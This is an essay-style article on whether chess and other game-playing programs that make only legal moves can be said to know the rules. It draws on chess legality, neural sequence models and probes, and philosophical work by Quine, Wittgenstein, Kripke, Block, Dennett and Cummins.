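# Whether game-playing programs that make only legal moves know the rules

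## The question and the kinds of program it concerns

Computer programs have played board games since the mid-twentieth century, and they have to choose moves that the rules allow. In older chess programs, a programmer wrote the rules into the code. Many newer programs use neural networks, which learn to play from examples or practice. Such a program can play thousands of games without making an illegal move, although nobody put a statement of the rules into it and nobody who inspects it will find one there. People say that both kinds of program "know the rules", but it is not obvious that the phrase fits either kind, or that it means the same thing for both. Answering the question requires deciding what it is to know a rule and finding out how particular programs work.

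### Which moves are legal

Chess is the main example, because its rules are exact and public. Under the Laws of Chess approved by FIDE (2022), the game's international federation, a move is legal when it meets every relevant requirement in the articles on how the pieces move. One can therefore treat the rules as a legal-move function, which takes the list of moves so far, a₁…aₖ, and returns the set of moves that may come next. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses W for this function and W(a₁…aₖ) for the set. Before White's first move the function returns twenty moves, and after checkmate it returns none. A game so far is legal if each move was in the set returned for the moves before it.

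The input is the whole game, because the positions of the pieces don't always determine which moves are legal. For example, suppose a game opens as follows, in Balogh and Jelasity's notation, which gives each move as its starting square and its destination: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5. White may now castle, which means moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting that rook on the square the king has just crossed. Suppose instead that both players move their kings forward and back: e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8. The pieces are back where they were and it is White's turn again, but White can't castle for the rest of the game because the king has moved.

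Whether an en passant capture is legal also depends on the previous move. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced one square, but only on the next move. After e2e4 a7a6 e4e5 d7d5, White may play e5d6 and remove the pawn on d5. After e2e3 a7a6 e3e4 d7d6 e4e5 d6d5, the same pieces stand on the same squares with White to move, but e5d6 is illegal because the black pawn reached d5 in two single steps.

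*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), an early design for a chess program, defines "position" broadly to include the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, and what the last move was. A program that stores those extra facts can discard the rest of the game record and still work out the legal moves.

### Soundness

Let m(s) be the move that a program chooses after the game so far, s, and let W(s) be the set of legal next moves. Balogh and Jelasity call the program sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal s that has at least one legal continuation.

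Making only legal moves is a weak condition in one respect. The program has to produce one legal move each turn, but it need not be able to produce every legal move, so a chess program could meet the condition without ever castling.

The word "every" makes it very strong in another respect. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ for a game of forty moves. Several thousand games without an illegal move are a tiny sample of these, and mostly a sample of the kind of game that people or programs tend to play. A single illegal move refutes soundness. Balogh and Jelasity built automatic opponents to look for one, and they found one for each of their 24 chess models. Human players don't have to meet this standard. Under FIDE's Laws, a player's first illegal move in a serious game adds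 two minutes to the opponent's clock, and the second normally loses the game.

Soundness also depends on how the program chooses its move. Many programs first assign a probability to each possible move. A program that always plays the most probable move can give illegal moves a little probability and still never play one. If it instead picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it will eventually play an illegal one.

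Some programs have a mask, a filter that removes illegal moves from the output before the program picks one. A program with a correct mask makes only legal moves, even if the rest of it produces random numbers. The mask usually gets its list of legal moves from code that a person wrote. So a record of only legal moves is weak evidence that a program knows the rules until it is clear whether the program used a mask, and whether the claim to knowledge is about the network alone or the network with its mask.

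### Three programs that move a knight

A much smaller example helps distinguish the possibilities. A knight moves two squares along a rank or file and one square to the side. Suppose there are three programs, each of which takes a square and returns the squares a knight could reach from it on an otherwise empty board.

The table program stores every possible knight move on an empty board as 336 pairs of squares, a "from" and a "to". The table lists eight destinations for d4 and two for the corner square a1. The program looks up a square and returns its destinations. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Knight Pattern* gives a compact form of this method, with one table entry for each of the 64 squares.

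The offset program stores eight pairs of numbers, such as "one to the right, two up". It adds each pair to the knight's coordinates and discards any result that lies off the board. From a1, six of the eight results are off the board, which leaves b3 and c2. The check for the edge is easy to get wrong. In a program that numbers the squares from 0 to 63, row by row, "one to the right, two up" means adding 17. For a knight on h1, which is square 7, that gives square 24, which is a4, on the opposite side of the board. The code in the wiki deletes results that have wrapped round like this. Working chess software often combines the two methods. For example, *laura_core 0.2.1* on Docs.rs, a published library of chess code, applies the offsets to all 64 squares in advance and saves the results as a table.

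The rule-reading program opens a text file that contains a written rule and works out the moves from it. Its code contains neither the pairs nor the offsets. Researchers in general game playing, a field that aims to produce programs that can play previously unseen games, build systems of this type. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes how these systems receive the rules at runtime in the Game Description Language, as a file of facts and logical rules in any order. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) lists the meanings of the language's few reserved words. For example, "legal" takes a player and an action and states that the action is a legal move for that player in the current state.

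*Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) gives an exact definition. Let G be the rules in the file and S the facts that hold in the current position. Action a is legal for player p if and only if "legal(p, a)" follows logically from G and S together. Roughly, a rule for the knight would let a player move a knight from x to y if it is the player's turn, the knight is on x, and y is two squares from x in one direction and one square in the perpendicular direction. The program derives the knight's eight destinations from d4, or its two from a1, by applying this rule to the facts, and it plays a different game if given a different file.

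On a chessboard, there are 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a different destination. The three programs accept the same 336 as knight moves and reject the rest, so nobody can tell the programs apart from their answers alone. If one program knows how a knight moves and another does not, they must differ in something other than their answers.

### The programs that people have built

A conventional chess engine has a move generator, a hand-written part that lists the legal moves in a position. Shannon's design already had one, made up of a routine for each type of piece and a controlling routine that goes over the board and calls them. The bishop's routine lists the empty squares along each diagonal until it meets a piece, and also lists that piece's square if the piece is the opponent's. The controlling routine then tries each listed move and discards those that leave the player's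 own king in check. Programmers call a move that has passed only the piece-by-piece tests "pseudo-legal" (Chessprogramming wiki, *Pseudo-Legal Move*).

Move generators don't have to look much like a rulebook. Stockfish, a leading present-day engine, runs its generator millions of times during a search, and sankethbk (2026) explains in *Move Generation* that, for speed, the generator often produces only one category of move, such as captures or escapes from check. Berliner (1975), in *A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program*, described an engine with four small generators, including one that lists all the pseudo-legal moves to a given square and another that lists all the pseudo-legal moves of a given piece. So even when a person wrote the rules into a program, there may be no single passage of code that contains them.

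The other programs depend on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, coded as numbers, goes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the results on. The last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each possible move. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them. The training procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that the layers pass along while they process one particular input. This activity differs from one position to the next, while the weights normally stay fixed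 after training.

A sequence model is a network that predicts the next item in a list. Balogh and Jelasity's models, with 12 layers and 86 million weights, are typical of those trained on game records, of which Othello-GPT, for the game of Othello, is the best known. The training data are lists of moves from half a million to 16 million games. The network receives each move as a starting square and a destination, with an extra symbol when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece. The lists don't show the board or identify the piece being moved, so a knight's move from g1 to f3 appears only as g1f3, and castling appears as e1g1.

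For his machine, Shannon coded each square as a whole number from −6 to 6, with one value for an empty square and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece, and chose where in memory to store those numbers. Nobody sets aside such a place in a sequence model, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to find out whether that activity carries the same information. Balogh and Jelasity's probe sorts each square into the same thirteen classes.

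A program described as "trained on game records" may also have had more help than the phrase suggests. In ordinary training, the target is only the move that somebody played. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their models on a target that spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves. Those models' weights still contain no written rule, but someone had to run a legal-move function to prepare the targets.

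Another kind of program learns to play and plans ahead. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, improves by playing against itself and looks ahead using a learned model of the game. The last kind is the general language model, a sequence model trained on all sorts of text, including rulebooks and game records. It can play by writing moves and can also state the rule for castling when a user asks, but what it states may have nothing to do with the moves it makes.

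### Legal play and good play

Whether a program knows the rules is a separate question from how well it plays. Shannon thought that a machine for perfect chess was impractical and that a machine for merely legal chess was trivial. He played a few games against a strategy of choosing legal moves at random, which never breaks the rules, and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. A program can also play strong moves in most positions but occasionally make an illegal one.

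Balogh and Jelasity point out that the rules and good strategy are hard to separate for networks that learn from records of good games. Such records contain neither terrible moves nor illegal ones, so a network that learns only to predict the next move has no way to distinguish moves that are missing because they are illegal from those that are missing because they are bad. This is one reason researchers also train networks on games of random legal moves, where a bad move is as likely to appear as a good one.

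### What "knowing the rules" can mean

Someone who says that a program knows the rules of chess may be claiming any of several things, and a program may satisfy one of them and fail another:

- The program conforms to the rules. It behaves as they require, for whatever reason.
- It follows the rules, which is to say that it behaves as they require because of them.
- It executes the rules. It runs instructions that do what the rules say, without storing the rules as data that it can consult.
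- It represents the rules. It holds some state whose content is the rule, and it can use that state in its reasoning.
- It has tacit knowledge of the rules, knowledge that one credits to it because of how its processing is organised, although it cannot state what it knows.
- It knows how to play, in the sense in which people know how to swim, as opposed to knowing that something is the case.
- It understands the game, including what the rules are for and what it is for a move to be against them.

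## Conforming to a rule and following it

The three knight programs return the same squares, so all three conform to the rule for the knight. Whether any of them follows the rule depends on why it returns those squares. Philosophers have asked the same question about people, usually with examples from grammar and arithmetic, and their answers apply to programs better in some respects than in others.

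### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark, one teaching English from an old-fashioned grammar that relies on Latin and the other from Otto Jespersen's modern grammar. The two grammars count exactly the same sentences as well formed, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. A falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies in the same sense. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because a rule guides behavior only when it is among the causes of that behavior.

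Quine added the condition that a rule guides someone's behaviour only if that person knows the rule and can state it. He accepted that, by this standard, no rules guide native speakers of English except a few they remember from school. Likewise, the en passant rule wouldn't guide a child who picked up chess by watching and can't explain the rule.

The Danish boys can both state the rules and act on them, because they learned the grammar as a set of statements and then applied it. Programs can do one without the other. A conventional engine's move generator causes it to play legal moves, but the engine can't state a rule. A general language model can state rules that don't affect its choice of moves. By Quine's standard, the engine is not guided by rules, and the language model is guided only if the rule it states also affects what it plays. If guidance is mainly about cause and effect, this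 standard seems too strict for the engine.

Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky wanted something between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that speakers have one particular grammar unconsciously in mind, rather than another that allows the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one grammar over its equivalent. It would have to come from behaviour other than accepting those sentences, such as a willingness to turn one kind of sentence into another. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms, but disagrees with it. With a program, investigators can also look inside it for evidence.

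Wilfrid Sellars described a different intermediate case. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars calls behaviour "pattern-governed" when it shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to behave otherwise. The creature need not intend to produce the pattern. Sellars had earlier given the example of a bee that dances after returning from a field of clover. The bee doesn't mean to perform a dance, but its turns and wiggles add up to one because natural selection favoured bees whose movements did.

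Training a neural network is quite close to this, since it makes the recorded moves more probable. If the records had shown knights moving three squares along a rank and one to the side, the network would have learned to move them that way. Its legal moves therefore occur because of a pattern in the records, although it does not intend to obey a rule. Whether it follows the rule depends on the meaning of "because of the rule". If the network has to consult the rule during the game, its training history is not enough to show that it follows the rule. If the rule only has to have shaped the process that produced the network, then the network follows it to some degree, though the pattern in the records also includes the players' preferences among legal moves.

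Sellars also thought that people could hold such behaviour to a standard without supposing that the thing acts on the standard. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and its owner can fault it for striking late. Likewise, an illegal move by a network can be a mistake even if the network was never trying to follow the rules.

### The pupil and the sceptic

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil for whom, unlike in the cases so far, it is unclear which rule is at issue. The pupil has learned to continue number series, and his teacher has tested him on "add 2" up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks that he has gone on in the same way. He understands "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on". The teacher can't correct him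 by pointing to the earlier exercises, because they fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's.

The teacher could offer a second rule for interpreting the first, but the pupil might misread that too. In section 201 Wittgenstein states the paradox this leads to. If some interpretation can make any course of action accord with a rule, another can make it conflict with the rule, and talk of accord or conflict becomes meaningless. He responds that some ways of grasping a rule don't involve interpreting it, and that people show this grasp, case by case, in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. He treats following a rule as a practice or custom, gives playing chess as one example, and adds in section 202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

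Saul Kripke turned the paradox into an explicit sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

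All her past answers agree with both functions. The sceptic doesn't question her arithmetic or her memory, and he admits that his suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that fact must make it true that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must show why she ought to answer 125. Kripke's sceptic considers about ten candidates, including her past behaviour, the instructions she has in mind, her dispositions and the workings of a machine, and rejects them all.

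Kripke proposed on Wittgenstein's behalf that people may say a speaker means plus when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, even though no fact about her alone makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports that he rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything as "insane and intolerable".

### The same argument in chess

Suppose that a program has played ten thousand games without an illegal move, and that none of them reached the position after e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 e8e7 e2e3 e7e6, in which both kings have walked out to stand behind their pawns. Call this position P. It is White's turn, and White's knight on g1 may go to e2, f3 or h3. Let W be the ordinary legal-move function, and define another function, Q:

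Q(s) = W(s), if the game so far, s, does not lead to P; Q(s) = {g1g3}, if it does.

Under Q, White's only legal move in P is to jump the knight two squares straight forward, after which the ordinary rules apply again. Someone who has seen only the record can't tell whether the program has been playing by W or by Q:

1. The record is finite. Ten thousand games of forty moves by each side contain at most 800,000 positions.
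2. Some legal positions are therefore missing from it. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10⁴³, and P is among those the record lacks.
3. W and Q return the same set of moves in every position except P.
4. So every move in the record is legal under W and legal under Q.
5. The record bears on which rule the program follows only by showing whether its moves were legal under that rule.
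6. So the record favours neither W nor Q.

If somebody steers the program into P and it plays g1f3, that refutes Q, but anyone can then write another function that departs from W in some other position the record still lacks. The record also contains only one move for each position, so a program that has never castled may be following a rule that forbids castling.

None of this makes it doubtful what the rules of chess are. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anyone means by "plus", and g1g3 is an illegal knight move whatever rule the program is following. Gustafsson, in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, explains that such a judgment depends on identifying the piece by its history in the game. Moving a piece from c1 to b3 is legal for a knight and illegal for a bishop. If a bishop were simply whatever moves like a bishop, nobody could say whether a knight had moved legally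 or a bishop illegally. The piece is a bishop because it started the game on c1. An observer who has the list of moves can therefore tell that a program has broken the rules of chess without knowing which rule it follows. But the list can't show that a program that has made only legal moves follows the rules of chess rather than some similar rule.

Most people will want to object to premise 5. There is more to a program than its record, and each of the obvious replies relies on something other than that record.

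### What a record leaves out

A program has dispositions as well as a history, so there is a fact about what it would play in P even if it never reaches P. Kripke's first objection to this reply, in the case of addition, is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. This objection does not apply to chess, at least in principle. The Laws now end a game in a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends, and the legal-move function has an enormous but finite number of inputs. A hand-written engine that keeps track of the position has a disposition for each of them.

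The dispositional account has trouble with mistakes, because people can be disposed to make them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who reliably answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6". Someone who reads her rule off her answers can't say that she is adding badly, only that she is doing something other than adding. The same problem arises if a programmer forgets to check for the edge of the board and the engine lets a knight on h1 land on a4. Chess programmers would call this a bug, but on the dispositional account the engine is a flawless program for a slightly different game. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the account came down to the difference between what someone is disposed to do and what they ought to do under a rule.

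One could set mistakes aside by asking what the program would do in ideal conditions. That deals with a faulty memory chip, which an engineer can identify without knowing anything about chess. It doesn't deal with the missing check, since there the machine runs exactly as its code directs. Nor does it deal with a trained network's illegal moves. When Balogh and Jelasity's 24 models made their illegal moves, the weights were doing the same arithmetic as in every other position. Strictly applied, the dispositional account implies that none of the 24 follows the rules of chess. Each follows a rule of its own, which nobody has written down and which agrees with chess most of the time. (A network may also do much worse on games longer than those it trained on, so the agreement can run out with length.)

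A more modest reply appeals to simplicity. Q is W with an extra clause, and after ten thousand ordinary games it would be foolish to bet on g1g3. With a hand-written engine it is very safe to bet against Q, because somebody would have had to write the extra clause, and anyone can search the code for it. Kripke answers that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas the sceptic asks what the fact is. That seems right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds for a program whose code is open to inspection, because the hypotheses are then about something people can check.

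Simplicity has been unreliable even as evidence of which rule a network has learned. The simplest account of a long run of legal moves is that the network has learned W, and this was false for all 24 models. A rule that a person can write down briefly isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. Simplicity also can't decide between rules that are about equally simple. Quine expected the same sentences to have quite different but comparably manageable grammars, and the table and the offsets for the knight are a small example.

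The natural reason to call the missing edge check a bug is that the programmer meant to write a chess program. *Computational Intention* distinguishes whether a specification and a program agree from which of them governs the other. If an engine and the Laws of Chess disagree about a knight on h1, the programmer corrects the engine.

Kripke thought that this only moved the problem. As Feser (2012) summarises the argument in *Kripke contra computationalism*, however many outputs a computer has produced, the next one might show that it was computing something like quus. Calling that output a malfunction assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is what program the machine is running. If the designer's intention settles that question, the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she intended W, given that she has never thought about P either. Kripke returned to machines in a 1984 lecture,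 which Burgess (2016) sets out from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* extends the argument to computers in general and concludes that it threatens the usual definition of them as physical machines that perform physical computations. Some readers will suspect the argument because its consequence is so large.

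Someone who accepts that people mean chess by "chess" can use the designer's intention to settle what a hand-written engine is supposed to do. The engine's rule then comes from its designer, so two engines with identical code would follow different rules if their programmers had intended different games. That may be acceptable for deciding what counts as a bug, but it is an odd basis for saying what the engine itself follows or knows. The designer's intention settles even less for a trained network. Its designers specified a system that predicts the next move in a game record, and a network can do that very well while occasionally giving an illegal move the highest probability. The designers may also want it to play legal chess, in which case they can judge it by W, but they did not write the weights with W in mind.

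The remaining reply appeals to the function that training aimed at. It doesn't apply directly to a hand-written engine, where the nearest thing to training is the programmer's testing and correction, and a set of tests is another finite record. For a network, whether the aim excludes Q depends on how one describes it. If the aim was to match the games in the training data, those games are also a finite record. If none of them reaches P, training gives the same score to a network that would play g1f3 in P and to one that would play g1g3. Suppose instead that the aim was to match the process that generated the games. If that process was a program that picked legal moves at random, the aim does exclude Q, because the program would reach P sooner or later and would never play g1g3 there. But the experimenter set this aim by running a legal-move function, and training tested the network against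 it only on a sample. If the games came from human players, the process was people choosing moves they thought were good, which is different from W.

The four replies therefore give different results for the two kinds of program. The code of a hand-written engine gives good grounds to rule out Q, and the programmer's purpose gives a reason to call departures from W errors. A trained network also computes a definite function, but as far as anyone has checked, that function isn't W, and nothing in the network's weights or training data marks the departures as errors. People can still call them errors, and under Kripke's proposal they may say that a network plays by the rules of chess once its moves agree with theirs in enough cases. However, the proposal requires only agreement, which can arise in very strange ways.

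### Playing from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. Block uses the story to show that brilliant play isn't always evidence that the player is brilliant. The story also shows that legal play isn't always evidence that the player knows the rules. As long as the grandmasters play legally, so does Jones, and he doesn't need to know how any of the pieces move.

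Block's main example, from 1981, is a machine that holds a conversation. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that a person could type in an hour in which one party says only sensible things. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next sentence. In a smaller version, the programmers choose one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark that could follow, and so on, forming a branching tree. Both versions respond sensibly to anything. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

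A chess version of Block's machine would store one legal move for every sequence of moves it could face. It wouldn't need Block's one-hour limit, because the rules of chess end every game. It would make only legal moves, and its dispositions would cover every case, so it would conform to the rules as completely as anything could. But it would only match the moves played so far against stored lists. If it knows the rules, knowing them is nothing more than conforming to them perfectly, which most people will find hard to believe.

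The example is convincing partly because the programmers did the thinking. If the conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Block contrasts this with a machine that has its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems, whose intelligence would belong to it even though people built it. The chess table likewise seems to pass on the work of whoever checked that its moves were legal, as a mask passes on the work of whoever wrote it. The example is also convincing because the machine does so little. Block says it lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

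McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that programmers don't have to think of the replies. If a computational model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could transform it into a table with the same answers, and the table would be an optimised version of the model. McDermott argues that anyone willing to credit the model with mental states should credit the table with them too, and that people miss this because they look at the simple lookup program and ignore the table. In chess, the procedure would be to run a conventional engine on every possible partial game and save its moves. The library laura_core does this on a small scale for the knight.

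This does show that a table need not record anyone's decisions about each case. It is less clear that the table has whatever knowledge of the rules the original program had. The table keeps the program's answers but not the processing that produced them, and Block claimed that the processing matters. To say that nothing is lost is to assume that he was wrong. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the conversation machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. Whatever its merits for conversation, this explanation can't apply to legal chess, because the chess table is built to make only legal moves.

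Other critics object to the size of the table. Block accepted an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. McDermott cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who think the example has no bearing on a test meant for the actual world. He also cites Dowe and Hajek, who would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it stores.

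In chess, a table that listed White's move for every possible course of the game would need more than 10⁵⁷ entries to cover games of forty moves, since each move has about 30 possible replies. A network with only 86 million weights can't store such a table, so it must have some other way of playing legally in game after game it has never seen. It could resemble a hybrid that Block also described, which combines a fairly small store of ready-made replies with a set of tricks. For example, it might have memorised the common openings and learned shortcuts that happen to give legal moves in most later positions.

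## Executing a rule and representing it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped to predict the rival's play, since opponents could usually chase its queen around the board. Yet Dennett added that although the program had explicit representations, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) opens *Inexplicit Information* with this story and asks what such a remark attributes to the program. The same question arises when people say that an engine with a move generator knows how knights move, since the engine may contain no statement about knights that it could consult.

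### Predicting a program from its beliefs

Dennett (1971) offered a general defence of remarks like the designer's. *Intentional Systems* describes three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, she traces the machine's electrical events until it prints a move. From the design stance, she works through the program's instructions, assuming that the machine carries them out properly. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent and asks which move would be best given its goals, its information about the position, and its constraints, which are the rules and the starting position. Dennett thought that the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent who wanted to avoid defeat had to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human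 player.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this strategy into an account of belief. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. If this reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, the thing is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". One of his examples is a chess computer that won't take a knight because it knows that the line of play that follows would lose it a rook. Another is a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, although one that only a person using the strategy can detect. This is hard to reconcile with a short textbook account, *The Intentional Stance*, which classes him as an eliminativist, someone sceptical of the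 whole vocabulary of beliefs and wishes.

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar view in 1982. He proposed that computer systems have a "knowledge level" above the level of their symbols and programs. At this level, an observer attributes goals and knowledge to a system and predicts that it will choose actions it knows will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is whatever the observer has to attribute to the system to make such predictions work. It need not resemble anything in the system's memory, since the structures that produce the behaviour belong to the level below.

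On either view, it is easy, perhaps too easy, to credit a chess engine with knowledge of the rules. An opponent predicting an engine's move has to assume it will be legal, but she can treat the rules as a fixed limit on the engine's options, as someone predicting where a train will go takes the track for granted. Dennett listed the rules this way, as constraints separate from the machine's information. The opponent needs to attribute beliefs about what is legal only when her prediction depends on them, as it does for the computer that leaves the knight alone because of a capture the rules would allow its opponent. For Shannon's random player, the best possible prediction is that it will play some legal move, and attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve that prediction.

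The intentional stance also ignores how a program works. Suppose someone filled a table like Block's with moves that were good as well as legal. An opponent could predict its play as well as an engine's, and by the same reasoning, so she would have the same grounds for saying that it knew the rules. Dennett could answer that the table and the engine would behave differently if someone asked about the rules or changed one, and that the stance would then give different results. That is a fair answer, but an opponent in an ordinary game never has to make those predictions, and whether they would come true depends on what is inside the program.

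### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In his 1982 paper *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett described three ways a system could contain information. Spitzer (2016) sets them out in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*.

An explicit representation is a physical object in the system that has content and that the system can interpret and use. The text file in the rule-reading knight program contains one. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. In Spitzer's example, if a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Likewise, the rule-reading program implicitly represents that a knight on d4 may go to e6, even before it derives this from the rule and the position.

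Dennett explained tacit representation with a pocket calculator. Its engineers arranged the circuits so that the output would conform to arithmetic, so when someone types 2 + 2, the calculator does not look up a rule that the answer is 4. It explicitly represents only the question, the answer and some intermediate results. Spitzer takes a tacit representation to be whatever in a system gives it a disposition like the calculator's. The system does not consult it. By contrast, a calculator that worked from a lookup table would use the table's entries as explicit representations.

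The table program is the crudest of the three, yet it has the most explicit representations, since each of its 336 pairs gives a move that a knight can make. None of those pairs is the rule. The program represents the rule implicitly at most in the sense that anybody who had all 336 pairs, and knew there were no others, could work it out, which the program itself has no means of doing. A program doesn't necessarily know everything that follows from what it has stored. The rules of chess, for example, imply whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody knows whether White can.

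### Information without a statement

Cummins accepts that it is common and useful to describe a system as having information it does not explicitly represent. He objects to doing this without asking how the description relates to what the system does represent.

Cummins first turns from the program's text to the representations that exist while it runs. A program might instruct the system to set the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever certain conditions hold. If those conditions usually arise early in the game, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the running system will construct the goal "deploy the queen", though that phrase appears nowhere in its code. The designer's remark would then be true simply because the system represents the goal explicitly. To set this case aside, Cummins supposes that the system, which he calls CHESS, never constructs such a goal, and he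 looks for other ways it could contain the information.

A rule could be implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Cummins describes a system for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if its memory doesn't record this. A badly designed CHESS might similarly consider its pieces from the lowest rated to the highest, and reach the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring routine favours aggressive moves, few opening moves by the lesser pieces will score well, and the program will reach the queen too soon.

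Legality is often control-implicit in this sense. If an engine like Shannon's evaluates only moves that have passed its test for check, then the fact that it is evaluating a move carries the information that the move is legal, and the engine doesn't have to label the move as legal.

Information can also be implicit in what Cummins calls the domain, the surroundings in which a system operates. He imagines directions to his house that consist of "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." They specify where he lives in the sense that a visitor could fairly complain if they led to the bus depot. But nobody could work out the location, or even tell whether directions to a friend's house led to the same place, without following them through the streets or on a detailed map. In the chess version, CHESS has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a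 way that leaves the queen as the only piece that can protect its knights. Cummins thinks it is then misleading to say that CHESS thinks it should bring the queen out, since it is the opponents who have that goal, if anyone does.

Block's Jones, who copies all his moves from two grandmasters, is an extreme case of legality that depends on the domain. A trained network may be a milder case. If its moves are legal partly because its opponents play the kinds of game in its training records, an opponent who plays differently may lead it to make an illegal move.

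### Instructions and rules in memory

Neither kind of information depends on a rule about queens. Cummins then argues that even a program that contains the relevant rule may not know it.

Cummins's example is FIXIT, a system for diagnosing faults in appliances, with the rule "If appliance doesn't start then find out if it is plugged in." FIXIT could store this rule in memory as something it can consult, or have it as an instruction in the program it runs. In the first case, Cummins is willing to say that FIXIT knows the rule. He adds that knowing the rule is different from knowing that an unplugged appliance won't start. A novice who believes only the latter has to work out that the plug needs checking, while the expert already knows what to do, so we would expect the novice to be slower and to make different mistakes.

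For the second case, he supposes that CHESS runs the instruction "If it is early in the game then deploy the queen." The programmer presumably believed that this was good advice, and CHESS behaves as though it believed so too. But Cummins thinks that CHESS represents the instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "If pulled then stretch". CHESS is disposed to bring out its queen in the same way that the rubber band is disposed to stretch. CHESS does have representations, though. When it carries out another instruction, to update the current position after the opponent has moved, it creates a representation of the position and stores it for later use.

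The instruction about the queen is in a program file on the computer's disk, but Cummins argues that this file is data for a system other than CHESS. On a general-purpose computer, that system is an interpreter, a program that reads other programs line by line and carries them out. The interpreter represents the rule about the queen, and CHESS is what results when the interpreter runs the file. If an engineer built CHESS directly into a circuit, it would play just as before, but no system would need to represent the program.

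Cummins holds that the main necessary conditions for knowledge and belief are that a representation exists in the system, that the system can use it as a premise in reasoning, and that it is open to assessment in the light of evidence. He does not claim that these conditions are sufficient. CHESS's representation of the position can meet them, but its instruction about the queen can't, because CHESS has no representation of the instruction to reason with or assess against evidence.

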